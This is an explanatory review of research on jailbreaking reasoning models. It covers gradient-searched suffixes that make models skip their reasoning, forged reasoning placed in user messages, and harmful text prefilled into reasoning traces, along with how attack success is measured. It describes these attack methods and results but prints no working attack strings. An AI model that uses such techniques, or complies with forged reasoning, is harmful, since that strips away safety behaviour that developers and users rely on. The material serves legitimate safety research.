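# Jailbreak attacks that steer reasoning models without retraining

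## How reasoning models answer, refuse and are attacked

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before its final answer. Examples include OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3. The chain of thought, or reasoning trace, helps with mathematics and programming. Developers also rely on it for safety, because the model can use it to work out that a request is harmful before replying. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Some jailbreaks of reasoning models stop the model from writing a trace or change what the trace contains. They do this through the input alone, without changing the model's weights (the numbers set during training).

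### From prompt to answer

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model writes one token at a time and picks each from a probability distribution that depends on all the text before it. Software wraps each user message in a chat template before the model reads it. The template is a fixed layout whose special tokens mark where each turn begins and ends. Reasoning models also use a pair of special tokens, called thought delimiters, to mark where the reasoning trace begins and ends. The model writes the trace, then the closing delimiter, then the answer. Many applications show the user only the answer.

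OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) documents one such format, for two models whose weights anyone can download. Special tokens assign each message to a channel: "analysis" for reasoning, "final" for the text that users see. The blog post *What Is Reasoning* explains that the trace is ordinary text, and that the model keeps it out of the final channel only because it was trained to. No mechanism forces the model to reason before it answers.

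The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes training the models on replies both with and without reasoning traces. Developers can then switch thinking off by having the chat template supply an empty thinking block, so an empty trace is sometimes a supported mode rather than a malfunction.

The arithmetic behind all this is short. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, in *To Think or Not to Think*, write the probability of a whole output as a product over its tokens, each conditioned on the input and on the tokens already written. Cut that product at the closing delimiter and it falls into two factors:

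p(trace, answer | input) = p(trace | input) × p(answer | input, trace)

This is the chain rule of probability, so it holds for any model and any input. An input can change the answer through either factor. It can change the trace factor by making a different trace likely, such as an empty one, and the answer then changes because it follows different text. Or it can change the answer factor while the trace stays the same. The trace may even state clearly that the request is harmful, but the model complies anyway because the input still influences every token of the answer. We can't tell from the final answer alone which of these happened, because its probability is a sum over all the traces the model might have written.

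Experimenters can separate the factors by holding the trace fixed. To study refusals, *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) keeps the trace, masks the words of the prompt one at a time, and measures how much the probability of the refusal changes. Any change must come through the answer factor. *RAPO* (2026) examines the trace itself, treating it as a chain of concepts, some of which carry a safety judgement. It argues that a model may comply with a harmful prompt when its trace contains too few of those judgements.

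### Why the first tokens matter

Developers usually teach refusal in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies, including refusals of harmful requests. Preference training, for example reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then makes the model more likely to give replies that graders favour. Both stages train on whole replies but mainly change how replies begin.

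*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) showed this on Llama 2 and Gemma models, which write no reasoning trace. On 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with one of two stock refusal phrases 96.1% of the time. The researchers then prefilled the responses of base models, which have had no safety training, by writing the first words of the model's turn for it to continue. The most effective refusal opening cut the rate of harmful output from 68.6% to 2.1% for the Llama base model and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Evidently, base models can already continue a refusal and need only its first few words. When the researchers instead prefilled the safety-trained models with the opening of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50% as the opening grew longer.

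Qi and colleagues point out that the training doesn't go deeper partly because people rarely write example replies that start to help and then refuse. Also, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the bad openings that reinforcement learning could penalise.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason why safety training barely changes the later tokens of a refusal. They use "autoregressive consistency" to mean a model's tendency to continue in the direction of the text it has already written. Once a refusal is under way, the base model already gives the next refusal token a high probability, so training has little left to correct. If that probability exceeds 1 − ε beyond some position, then at the start of safety training the gradient of the next-token distribution with respect to the weights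 is smaller than C√(2ε), where C bounds how strongly the weights affect the model's raw scores. Small gradients produce small updates, so the later tokens stay roughly as they were. Real models satisfy the assumption only loosely. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the measured probabilities rise sharply after the first few positions but level off at around 0.5, well below 1, and Lyu and colleagues accept that this supports a weaker version of the claim.

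Even so, training does not have to be shallow. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a defence in which the model writes an assessment before it decides. With this defence, the difference between the trained and untrained versions spreads across the assessment and peaks near the token that states the decision.

### Refusing directly, or reasoning about rules first

In December 2024, Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, the idea of teaching a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) contrasts this method with RLHF and with Constitutional AI, in which an AI system grades replies against written principles. Both older methods use the rules to help produce training labels, but the model being trained never sees the rules and has to infer them from examples.

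Deliberative alignment trains a reasoning model to recall safety rules that are not in its prompt. OpenAI first trains the model to be helpful, with no safety data. It then gives a model safety-related prompts together with the relevant rules, and collects replies whose reasoning traces discuss those rules. It deletes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the edited prompts and the replies. OpenAI then applies reinforcement learning, using a reward model that can read the rules. It reported that o1, trained this way, was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at resisting jailbreaks and at avoiding over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). However, o1 differed from those models in much more than its safety training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of deliberative alignment.

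A model that refuses directly has to start its answer with the right words, while a model that reasons about rules has to produce a sound reasoning trace and then an answer that follows from it. An attacker who can empty or corrupt the trace might therefore remove the model's safety, depending on how much the trace contributed to it.

Thinking may have little effect on whether a reasoning model complies or refuses. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) gave four open-weight reasoning models 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless prompts. They sampled 32 replies to each prompt with thinking on and 32 with thinking off, then compared the majority verdicts. Depending on the model and the set of prompts, 70–97% of verdicts stayed the same. Thinking did not improve any model on both harmful and harmless prompts. It pushed Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning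 towards compliance, and GPT-OSS-20B towards refusal. OpenAI used deliberative alignment on GPT-OSS-20B, which may explain the difference, but this is only one model.

### What an attacker can reach

*Safety in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by their aim: changing the length of the reasoning, making the answer wrong, injecting instructions, or jailbreaking the model.

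Jailbreak attacks differ in the access they require. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and gradients, and can use them to search automatically for an adversarial suffix, a string that changes the model's behaviour when added to the input. A black-box attacker has neither, but can build a suffix on an open model and try it on the closed one. Researchers call it transfer when this works. Prefilling needs no gradients, but the attacker must be able to write the start of the model's reply. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can do this, and Qi and colleagues noted in 2024 that Anthropic's interface for Claude also allowed it.

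Attacks also differ in whether they change the model's weights. A training-free attack works only through the input, while a training-based attack changes the weights, for example by fine-tuning the model on poisoned data to plant a backdoor. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger.

### Two things called "attack success rate"

Zhu and colleagues define attack success rate as the share of samples on which the model skips its thinking. They measured it on competition mathematics problems, which contain nothing to refuse, so the survey by Wang and colleagues lists their attack among those that make answers wrong, not among jailbreaks. Most jailbreak papers use "attack success rate" for the share of harmful requests that the model answers. Calling the first measure "skip rate" and the second "harmful-compliance rate" distinguishes them.

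The skip rate and the harmful-compliance rate can diverge widely. Suppose a researcher adds a suffix to 100 harmful requests, and each time the model writes no trace and refuses in a single sentence. The skip rate is 100% and the harmful-compliance rate is 0%. The suffix has moved all the probability in the factorisation's trace factor onto the empty trace, while the answer factor still favours refusal. This outcome is plausible, given how many verdicts stayed the same when Ri and colleagues switched thinking off.

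The skip rate can also overstate how often a model skips reasoning, because it counts empty thinking blocks and a model can reason elsewhere. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined a model trained to decide for itself when to think. On competition mathematics, its "non-thinking" replies averaged 10,845 tokens, against 11,976 for the thinking ones, because the model had moved its reasoning past the closing delimiter. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found something similar in Qwen3-8B, which in its official no-thinking mode still averaged 4,062 tokens on such problems and sometimes second-guessed itself in the visible answer. The empty block did not stop the model from reasoning, though it did lower accuracy from 63% to 24%.

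### Who decides that a model complied

Researchers measure harmful compliance with a set of harmful requests and a judge that decides whether each reply counts as a success for the attacker. HarmBench and StrongREJECT are two common benchmarks. The judge may be a person, a program that looks for refusal phrases, a small classifier built for the task, or a general language model with grading instructions.

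OpenAI's StrongREJECT results for o1 and the gpt-oss models are not directly comparable, because OpenAI scored them differently. For o1, it reported a score called "goodness@0.1". For the gpt-oss models, it put known StrongREJECT jailbreaks into its own test prompts and used its own graders to measure the share of replies that were not unsafe.

Judges make mistakes, and the mistakes don't cancel out. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the formula. If α is the true compliance rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, then on average

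measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each comply half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's replies. The judge nevertheless scores one model at 60% compliance and the other at 46%. It counts 90% of the first model's compliant replies and 30% of its non-compliant ones as compliance, compared with 76% and 16% for the second model. Judge errors can also distort comparisons between attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that suffixes of garbled text may provoke confused replies that judges mistake for compliance, which would inflate the measured success of attacks that use such suffixes.

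Model rankings seem to change less than success rates when the judge changes. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) scored 79 models with a keyword judge and with GPT-4o mini. The keyword judge counted more successes, but the two rankings had a correlation of 0.87. Agreement between judges is weaker in finer-grained work. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), classifications based on GPT-4o matched those based on the main judge, Llama Guard, for 8 of 11 experimental conditions.

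The number of tries matters as much as the judge. If a request succeeds 1% of the time, an attacker who samples 392 replies has a 98% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times per request at a high randomness setting, without a jailbreak, and got a success rate of 83%.

Evaluators of reasoning models must also choose which text the judge reads. Ri and colleagues label only the final answer. A judge that also read the reasoning trace could rate more of the same replies unsafe, since studies surveyed by Wang and colleagues found that traces are often less safe than the answers that follow them.

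## Experiments that make a model skip its reasoning

*To Think or Not to Think*, which Zhu and colleagues presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025, is the main study of skipped reasoning. They started from jailbreaks that make a model comply by forcing it to open its reply with a few agreeable words, and asked whether thought delimiters could have a similar effect. If the model's turn already begins with an opening and a closing delimiter, with nothing between them, the model might go straight to the answer, because an answer usually follows a closing delimiter.

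They named this weakness the unthinking vulnerability. They define a model as having it if inserting the pair of delimiters after every input makes the model skip the trace and write only the answer. If an output is factorised into trace and answer, the insertion fixes the trace as empty and leaves only the answer factor. Nobody can test every input, so researchers measure a skip rate instead.

### Editing the chat template

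To test the idea, Zhu and colleagues edited the chat templates of seven open-weight models to insert an empty reasoning block after the question. Four of them, with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, were smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on text generated by the full DeepSeek-R1. The others were Light-R1-7B-DS, Open-R1-7B and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Each model attempted the 30 competition mathematics problems in AIME 2024 with both the original and the edited template.

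Four of the models skipped their reasoning on all 30 problems, two skipped it on 28, and one on 27, which gives skip rates of 90–100%. Reply length and accuracy each fell by 63–97% of its original value, depending on the model, and by about 80% on average. Without the edit, QwQ-32B solved 73.3% of the problems in replies averaging 15,276 tokens, so an 80% fall would leave it solving about 15%. In a simpler example from the researchers, a model asked to count the r's in "strawberry" answered three with its reasoning and two without it.

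Since the weights and the problems stayed the same, the edit must have caused the fall. But editing the template is hardly a practical attack, because users don't control it, and Zhu and colleagues consider the edit impractical once a model is in use. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes the same edit as an official way to turn reasoning off. The seven models in the template test have no such official switch, but an empty block had much the same effect on them.

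DeepSeek's R1 models sometimes skip their reasoning even without an attacker. In its usage notes for the series, DeepSeek warns that the models tend to write an empty reasoning block in response to certain queries, which can hurt performance, and it recommends forcing every reply to begin with the block's opening delimiter. An attacker who wants an empty trace from these models therefore only has to make an existing behaviour more likely.

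### Searching for a suffix

An attacker who controls only the user's message has to get the model to write the empty block itself. Zhu and colleagues treated this as an optimisation problem. They looked for a suffix s that minimises the loss

L(s) = −log p(empty block | question + s)

where log is the natural logarithm. If the model gives the empty block a probability of one in a million, the loss is 13.8. At a probability of one half it is 0.69, and at 99% it is 0.01. The logarithm makes small improvements visible. Raising the probability from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand lowers the loss by 2.3, exactly as much as raising it from one in ten to certainty. A search can therefore make measurable progress long before the model ever writes an empty block.

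The block consists of two tokens, so the chain rule splits the loss into two terms:

L(s) = −log p(opening delimiter | question + s) − log p(closing delimiter | question + s, opening delimiter)

Reasoning models normally write the opening delimiter anyway, which suggests that most of the loss comes from the second term. This would also explain why DeepSeek's remedy gives little protection. About a week after releasing R1, DeepSeek changed the template to supply the opening delimiter, which removes only the first term. Zhu and colleagues adapted their methods to the new template and tested them on DeepSeek-R1-1.5B with MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems that are mostly easier than AIME's. The skip rate from the template edit fell from 99.2% to 98.7%. The suffix attack's skip rate stayed at 100%, and its average search grew from about 8 steps to about 10.

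Zhu and colleagues took their search method from earlier work on jailbreaks. It uses the model's gradients to estimate which token substitutions would lower the loss, tests some of them and keeps the best. Computing the gradients requires white-box access. The suffixes it finds look like strings of unrelated words and symbols.

The attack made models skip their reasoning on 86–100% of MATH-500 problems and 73–100% of AIME problems when it used a separate suffix for each question. The table gives Zhu and colleagues' results for eight models, the seven from the template test plus Marco-o1-7B. "Accuracy lost" is the drop in accuracy as a share of the model's normal score.

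| Model | Search steps (MATH-500) | Skip rate (MATH-500) | Accuracy lost (MATH-500) | Skip rate (AIME) | Accuracy lost (AIME) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 8 | 100% | 41% | 100% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 34 | 97% | 40% | 100% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 55 | 99% | 33% | 93% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 170 | 94% | 27% | 87% | 61% |
| Marco-o1-7B | 153 | 91% | 40% | 100% | 100% |
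| Light-R1-7B-DS | 24 | 100% | 32% | 100% | 82% |
| Open-R1-7B | 103 | 86% | 59% | 73% | 79% |
| QwQ-32B | 20 | 100% | 50% | 100% | 86% |

Telling a model to skip its reasoning works far less well than adding the suffixes. When Zhu and colleagues told the two smallest DeepSeek models to answer without thinking, the models skipped their reasoning 2.5% and 3.4% of the time. Putting ten worked examples in the prompt, half of them without reasoning, never worked. The suffixes therefore don't seem to act as instructions that the model follows.

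The accuracy figures are harder to interpret than the skip rates, because the attack both removes the trace and adds a string of nonsense to the question. Open-R1-7B lost 59% of its accuracy on MATH-500 while skipping its reasoning on 86% of the problems, but it lost only 23% when a fine-tuned version of the attack made it skip on every problem. The nonsense may have caused part of the larger loss, or the fine-tuning may have taught the model to answer better without a trace. A run with random strings of the same length would have helped to separate these explanations, but Zhu and colleagues don't report one. On AIME, the missing trace probably accounts for most of the loss, since the template edit caused similar falls without adding any nonsense.

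### One suffix for many questions and models

Because a separate search for every question would be slow, Zhu and colleagues optimised a single suffix on ten MATH-500 problems and added it to the other 490. The skip rate was 98% for DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, 95% for the 7B model, 93% for the 14B and 92% for the 32B. On AIME problems, which the search had not used, the same suffixes reached 97%, 90%, 83% and 83%, respectively.

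These suffixes evidently don't depend much on the particular question. One likely reason is that this attack always targets the same two tokens, whereas a jailbreak suffix typically targets an opening that restates the particular request. Still, both sets of problems are mathematics, so a suffix that works across competition problems may not work on a request for legal advice or programming help. The researchers also tested reuse only on DeepSeek's models.

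The researchers then tested black-box attacks by optimising suffixes on two models and trying them on others. Suffixes optimised on the 1.5B and 7B models made the 14B model skip its reasoning on 90% of MATH-500 problems and the 32B model on 75%. Suffixes optimised on the 7B and 14B models produced skip rates of 94% on the 1.5B model and 83% on the 32B model. On AIME, the rates ranged from 73% to 83%.

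This test is only loosely "black-box", because the attacker could practise on models closely related to the target. All the models belong to the DeepSeek-R1 family and learned to reason from text generated by the same larger model. This setup could be realistic when a company builds a private model on a public one, but the results don't show whether a suffix built on DeepSeek's models would work on one from Alibaba or OpenAI. The researchers also collected many candidate suffixes and ranked them before trying them on the target. The reported rates may therefore reflect the best of several attempts, which would make them higher than the rate for a single suffix chosen in advance.

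### Are larger models harder to attack?

Zhu and colleagues conclude that more capable models are harder to attack, because the search takes longer on them. This fits the results within the DeepSeek-R1 family well. As the models grow, the number of search steps rises from 8 to 34 to 55 to 170 on MATH-500 and from 11 to 211 on AIME. Reused suffixes also work somewhat less often on the larger models.

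The pattern does not hold across model families, where neither size nor ability predicts how long the search takes. QwQ-32B is as large as the biggest DeepSeek model in the study and has the highest normal AIME score of the eight models, yet the search needed only 20 steps on MATH-500 and 21 on AIME, and it succeeded on every problem. The four 7B models needed 24 to 153 steps on MATH-500. Marco-o1-7B needed the most, although it is the weakest model in the study, with normal scores of 72% on MATH-500 and 23% on AIME.

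A better predictor might be how likely the model is to write an empty reasoning block without an attack. If that probability is one in a hundred, the search starts from a loss of 4.6, compared with 13.8 at one in a million, so it has to reduce the loss much less. Differences in training data could easily produce such a gap, and DeepSeek's warning about skipped reasoning shows that some models write empty blocks unprompted. This is a guess, since Zhu and colleagues don't report the starting losses, but someone with the same models could measure them with little compute.

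### What the attack requires and what it achieves

The attacker has to know which delimiters the target uses. This is easy for an open-weight model, because the chat template comes with the weights. It is harder for closed models, and Zhu and colleagues write that they can't currently apply the attack to models such as o1. In the talk *Unthinking Vulnerability of Large Reasoning Models*, Wu (2025), the study's senior author, described the suffix attack as easier than the fine-tuned version because the attacker doesn't have to interfere with training. The suffix attack does take less effort, but the search for a suffix still requires the weights of the target or a closely related model.

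Someone who adds a suffix to their own mathematics question harms only themselves, by getting a worse answer. To harm anyone else, the attacker would have to insert the suffix into another person's prompt, for example through a document that the model reads. Zhu and colleagues always placed the suffix at the end of the question, so their results don't establish that it would still work in the middle of a long document.

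In a jailbreak, the incentives are different because the user is the attacker and wants the model to misbehave. The study provides little evidence about this case because the researchers scored the attack only on mathematics and used a loss function with no term for the content of the answer. They also include a safety monitor that cuts reasoning short when the trace turns risky, so they clearly don't assume that less reasoning means more harm.

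*Practical Reasoning Interruption Attacks on Reasoning Large Language Models* (Cui and Zuo, 2025) discusses adversarial prompts that halt DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and produce an empty reply.

### Empty blocks that do not stop the reasoning

In *When Can Large Reasoning Models Save Thinking*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) got much lower skip rates from one of the same models, QwQ-32B. They filled its reasoning block with a short statement that the thinking was finished, asked for the final answer straight away, and sorted the replies by hand. The model answered directly 71.9% of the time on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school word problems, but only 23.6% of the time on MATH-500. In most of the remaining cases it wrote fresh reasoning followed by a second closing delimiter, and occasionally it reasoned without marking the end.

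QwQ-32B had a skip rate of 100% in the template test on AIME and under the suffix attack on both sets of problems. Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. One study used an empty block, and the other used a block containing a sentence. The problems also differed in the template test, though not under the suffix attack on MATH-500. The two groups may also have counted different things. For the suffix attack, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues stopped each search once the reply started with an empty block, while Zhu, Liu and colleagues looked for reasoning anywhere in the reply. A model that writes an empty block and then reasons at length could therefore count as skipping its reasoning by the first method but not by the second.

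Zhu, Liu and colleagues suggest that QwQ-32B's reasoning is harder to switch off because the model learned to reason through reinforcement learning. They contrast it with a DeepSeek model that learned from written examples of reasoning and, in earlier work, consistently skipped its reasoning when prompted in this way. The explanation is plausible, but they compare only two models, which also differ in other ways.

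They also looked for a signal inside QwQ-32B that would predict its behaviour. Just after the planted statement, the model gave the closing delimiter an average probability of 78% on questions it then answered directly, against 70% on questions where it resumed explicit reasoning. When the model was about to answer directly, its attention (the mechanism that weights earlier text when it picks the next token) also gave more weight to the planted statement and less to the user's message. These are correlations over questions of unequal difficulty. On MATH-500, the questions where the model resumed reasoning also had much longer traces under normal conditions, averaging 10,788 tokens against 5,714 for those it answered directly.

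The transfer results of Zhu, Zhang and colleagues hint at the same behaviour. In one test, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B skipped its trace on 25 of the 30 AIME problems, but its average reply shrank by only 35%, to about 8,700 tokens. If the other five replies kept their usual length of about 13,400 tokens, the 25 that counted as skipped would average about 7,800. Even if the other five had each run to 30,000 tokens, the limit in the study's normal runs, the 25 would still average nearly 4,500. Replies this long suggest that the model may have kept reasoning after skipping its trace, though some of the text may have been rambling, and accuracy fell by 88%.

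Models with an official switch for turning thinking off also reason in their answers. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* used another language model to classify the replies of three Qwen3 models with thinking off. The classifier labelled 92–100% of the replies as containing reasoning in the visible answer, depending on the model and the benchmark, though this category is broad enough to include an ordinary worked solution. Turning thinking off removed most of the second-guessing but left the step-by-step working. Across its MATH-500 replies, Qwen3-8B used words that signal second thoughts, such as "wait" and "hmm", 646 times with thinking off and 83,703 times with thinking on.

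How much reasoning leaks into the answer depends partly on training. The researchers trained their own switchable models and got shorter answers in no-thinking mode by using more data, raising the share of examples without reasoning traces, and teaching the model to reason before teaching it to switch. Their final recipe cut the average no-thinking reply on MATH-500 from 1,085 tokens to 585, and the number of reflective words from 5,917 to 522.

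### How much accuracy survives without a trace

A model that can work through a problem in its answer may not need a reasoning trace. Ma, He and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* by giving DeepSeek's 32B model a dummy reasoning block and letting it write a solution. They used seven sets of problems in mathematics, programming and formal theorem proving, where a computer checks each proof.

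On the two theorem-proving sets the model did about as well without its trace, using 3.3–3.7 times fewer tokens. These were not easy problems. OpenAI's o1 managed only 30% on one of the sets. On the other five sets, including AIME, the model did worse without a trace when it had a single attempt, and caught up when it had many. Ma and colleagues measured this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and gets c of them right, the estimate for that problem is

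pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Two correct answers out of ten give a pass@1 of 20%, but a pass@5 of 78%. Catching up at a large k is therefore useful when a computer can pick out the correct attempt, as in theorem proving. It is little comfort to a user who asks once and gets a wrong answer.

Ma and colleagues also gave both methods the same number of tokens. With about 700 tokens on AMC 2023, another mathematics competition, the model scored 51.3% without a trace and 28.9% with one. This comparison favours skipping, because the experimenters cut off a trace that normally runs to thousands of tokens and made the model answer. With around 3,500 tokens, the model again did better with a trace on single attempts. On programming tasks, it did better with a trace even on small budgets, and removing the trace saved few tokens.

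Ma and colleagues found that DeepSeek's model without a trace clearly beat an ordinary Qwen model of the same size and architecture on AIME, programming and theorem proving. On AMC 2023 and a set of Olympiad problems, the ordinary model caught up once it had enough attempts. Training a model to reason evidently improves its answers even when it writes no trace, at least on the first three tasks. This bears on the suffix attack because it counts against Zhu, Zhang and colleagues' description of a model that skips its trace as falling back to the less thoughtful answers of an ordinary language model.

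How much accuracy a model loses without its reasoning depends largely on how hard the problems are. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* reports that switching off thinking lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 10 points on MATH-500, from 93% to 83%, and by 39 points on the harder AIME. *AdaptThink* (2025), which trains models to decide when thinking is worthwhile, found the same pattern within one set of mathematics problems. With an empty thinking block, a reasoning model did as well as usual on the three easiest difficulty levels, and slightly better on the easiest. Thinking brought notable gains only on the hard problems. The template test used only AIME, so its average fall of about 80% comes from problems where a reasoning trace is especially useful.

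Yet difficulty doesn't fully explain the failures, because QwQ-32B failed on easy problems too. In the experiment by Zhu, Liu and colleagues, the model was 38% accurate on the GSM8K questions it answered directly, compared with 94% on the same questions when it could think normally. On MATH-500, the figures were 53% and 99%. Many of the wrong answers were close, sometimes off by a single digit. When the model ignored the planted statement and reasoned anyway, its accuracy held up. As a result, the statement reduced overall accuracy more on the easier set, from 94% to 53% on GSM8K compared with 97% to 87% on MATH-500.

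The length of the replies suggests why. QwQ-32B's direct answers averaged 35 tokens on GSM8K and 29 on MATH-500, which is barely enough to state a result. The prompt had asked for the final answer immediately, so the model skipped its reasoning trace and showed no working in its reply either. In the experiments by Ma and colleagues, the model skipped the trace but still wrote out a solution. An empty reasoning block seems to do a lot of damage only when the model can't work through the problem in its reply. Skip rates don't show whether it could.

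Newer models may depend less on their traces for some simple tasks. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested models on operations on individual characters, similar to counting the r's in "strawberry". Qwen3.6-27B scored higher with thinking off than on when the prompt included one worked example. Gemma4-31B scored almost the same either way on four tasks where its scores were near the ceiling. Even with a skip rate of 100%, an attack that empties the trace would do little to lower these models' scores on such tasks.

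## Experiments that insert text into the reasoning

An attacker can also write part of the reasoning trace instead of emptying it. If attackers can prefill the model's turn, they can write the opening of the trace directly. Otherwise, they can put text that looks like reasoning in the user's message, or in a web page that the model will read, and hope that the model treats it as its own.

### Forged reasoning in the user's message

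Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied attackers who can't edit the model's reasoning trace. Chat templates tag each stretch of text with a role, such as user, tool or the model's own reasoning. Developers train models to give these roles different authority. A model should follow the user, treat tool output only as information, and act on the conclusions of its own reasoning. Ye and colleagues argue that models identify a role more by how the text sounds than by its tags, a failure they call role confusion.

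To test the idea, the researchers had a second language model write a piece of reasoning for each of the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT. Each piece imitated the target model's style and concluded that the request was allowed. The researchers added this text to the request and sent both as one ordinary user message. They made only one attempt per request and had no access to the target model's weights.

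Six OpenAI models complied with 0–4% of the bare requests. With the forged reasoning, gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini complied more than 80% of the time, and three GPT-5 models 17–52% of the time. Models from three other developers (GLM-4.6, Kimi-K2-Instruct and MiniMax-M2) complied 74–92% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the forgeries and judged the replies, which is a weakness, but it also judged those to the bare requests, so a generally lenient judge wouldn't explain a gap this large.

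The wording of the forged reasoning affected the attack's success far more than the quality of its argument. The harmful-compliance rate was 60% when the forgery gave a reason plainly unrelated to the request, and 63% when the reason was plausible. When Ye and colleagues had a language model reword each forgery to keep its argument but remove the target model's characteristic phrasing, the rate fell from 61% to 10%. Style may not explain the whole drop, because rewording can also change other things, such as how definite a conclusion sounds.

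Ye and colleagues also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to identify which role's tags surrounded a passage. They trained them on identical web text placed in different tags, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. In a test conversation with gpt-oss-20b, the probe assigned the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The average was 83% with all the tags removed and 85% with the whole conversation tagged as user text. In the jailbreak experiment, the average was 79% for forged reasoning, 68% for the model's genuine reasoning, and 29% for the reworded forgeries.

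The probe's reading also predicted whether the attack would work. Among 626 attempts, the success rate rose from 9% in the group with the lowest readings to 90% in the group with the highest. Half of these attempts used reworded forgeries, so the trend partly reflects the result about style. A separate test on agents avoids this problem. In 1,000 attempts, the researchers hid in web pages the same command to upload a private file, varying only the text around it. Success rose from 2% to 70% as the command registered more strongly as user text on the probe. The researchers probed only four open-weight models with 20–120 billion parameters, so the internal evidence doesn't cover GPT-5.

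Later work suggests that style is only one of the cues models use. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, gave models conversations with misleading cues and asked whether a snippet came from a tool. In some conversations, the wording pointed to the wrong sender. In others, the messages were random web text and the only misleading cues were fake chat-template markers. Wording hardly ever fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but fake markers did. GPT-5.4 had more trouble with wording than with markers. These tests concern users and tools, so they qualify the general theory but don't retest forged reasoning. Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026), in *I Think, Therefore I Attack*, tested forged reasoning on newer open-weight models and found that the effects of style and of thought tags varied by model.

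### Text placed in the trace itself

In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) prefilled the reasoning traces of five DeepSeek models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The inserted text was rambling, wrong, about a different question, or about a slightly altered version of the original question. They left the reasoning block open so that the model could change course, then measured its accuracy on mathematics, science and programming problems.

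When asked to assess irrelevant passages, the larger models recognised almost all of them as unhelpful. They did far worse when their own reasoning contained the same passages, and accuracy fell by as much as 92% of its original value. Yang and colleagues read 30 failures of the 70B model after a short irrelevant insertion, and in 28 of them the model had continued with the wrong topic. It questioned itself in 29 of the 30, but only about details of the wrong problem.

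Larger models were not better at recovering from short irrelevant passages. When the inserted text was the first tenth of a reasoning trace about another question, the smallest DeepSeek model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. In two other model families, recovery also stayed flat or got worse as model size increased.

Yang and colleagues then ran a jailbreak version of the experiment with 200 harmful requests from HarmBench. When the user asked a harmless question and the researchers inserted a harmful request into the reasoning trace, along with a short text urging compliance, the smallest model in each of the three families was the most robust. When the harmful request and nearly the same text were in the user's message instead, the larger DeepSeek models were more robust than the smaller ones.

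A model with harmful text in its trace can pass the test by returning to the user's harmless question, and the smallest models did this most often. This is not possible when the harmful request is in the user's message. The small models' advantage may therefore come partly from sticking to the user's question rather than from recognising harm.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, kept the harmful request in the user's message and changed only the start of the reasoning trace, making one model continue from the first 200 words of another's. With openings from DeepSeek's 1.5B model, the least safe of the group, the 32B model's share of safe answers on StrongREJECT fell from 72% to 35%. Openings from the 32B model raised the 1.5B model's share from 14% to 51%. When either model continued from its own openings, its share changed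 by only one or two points, so prefilling alone had little effect. The 1.5B model's openings also lowered the share for Qwen3-4B, which Alibaba trained separately, from 95% to 77%.

### Why robustness in one position need not carry over

The chain rule shows how a model can resist harmful text in the user's message and still follow it in the trace. Let e be the opening of a trace and r the rest of it. When the model writes everything itself,

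p(e, r, answer | input) = p(e | input) × p(r, answer | input, e)

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can make p(e | input) tiny for any harmful opening e. An attacker who writes e into the trace removes that factor, leaving only the probability that the model continues from e to a harmful answer. Suppose that a model opens its trace with a plan to comply in one of every 1,000 tries, and that it follows such a plan through to a harmful answer 90% of the time. It then gives harmful answers in this way 0.09% of the time without interference, and 90% of the time when an attacker inserts the plan.

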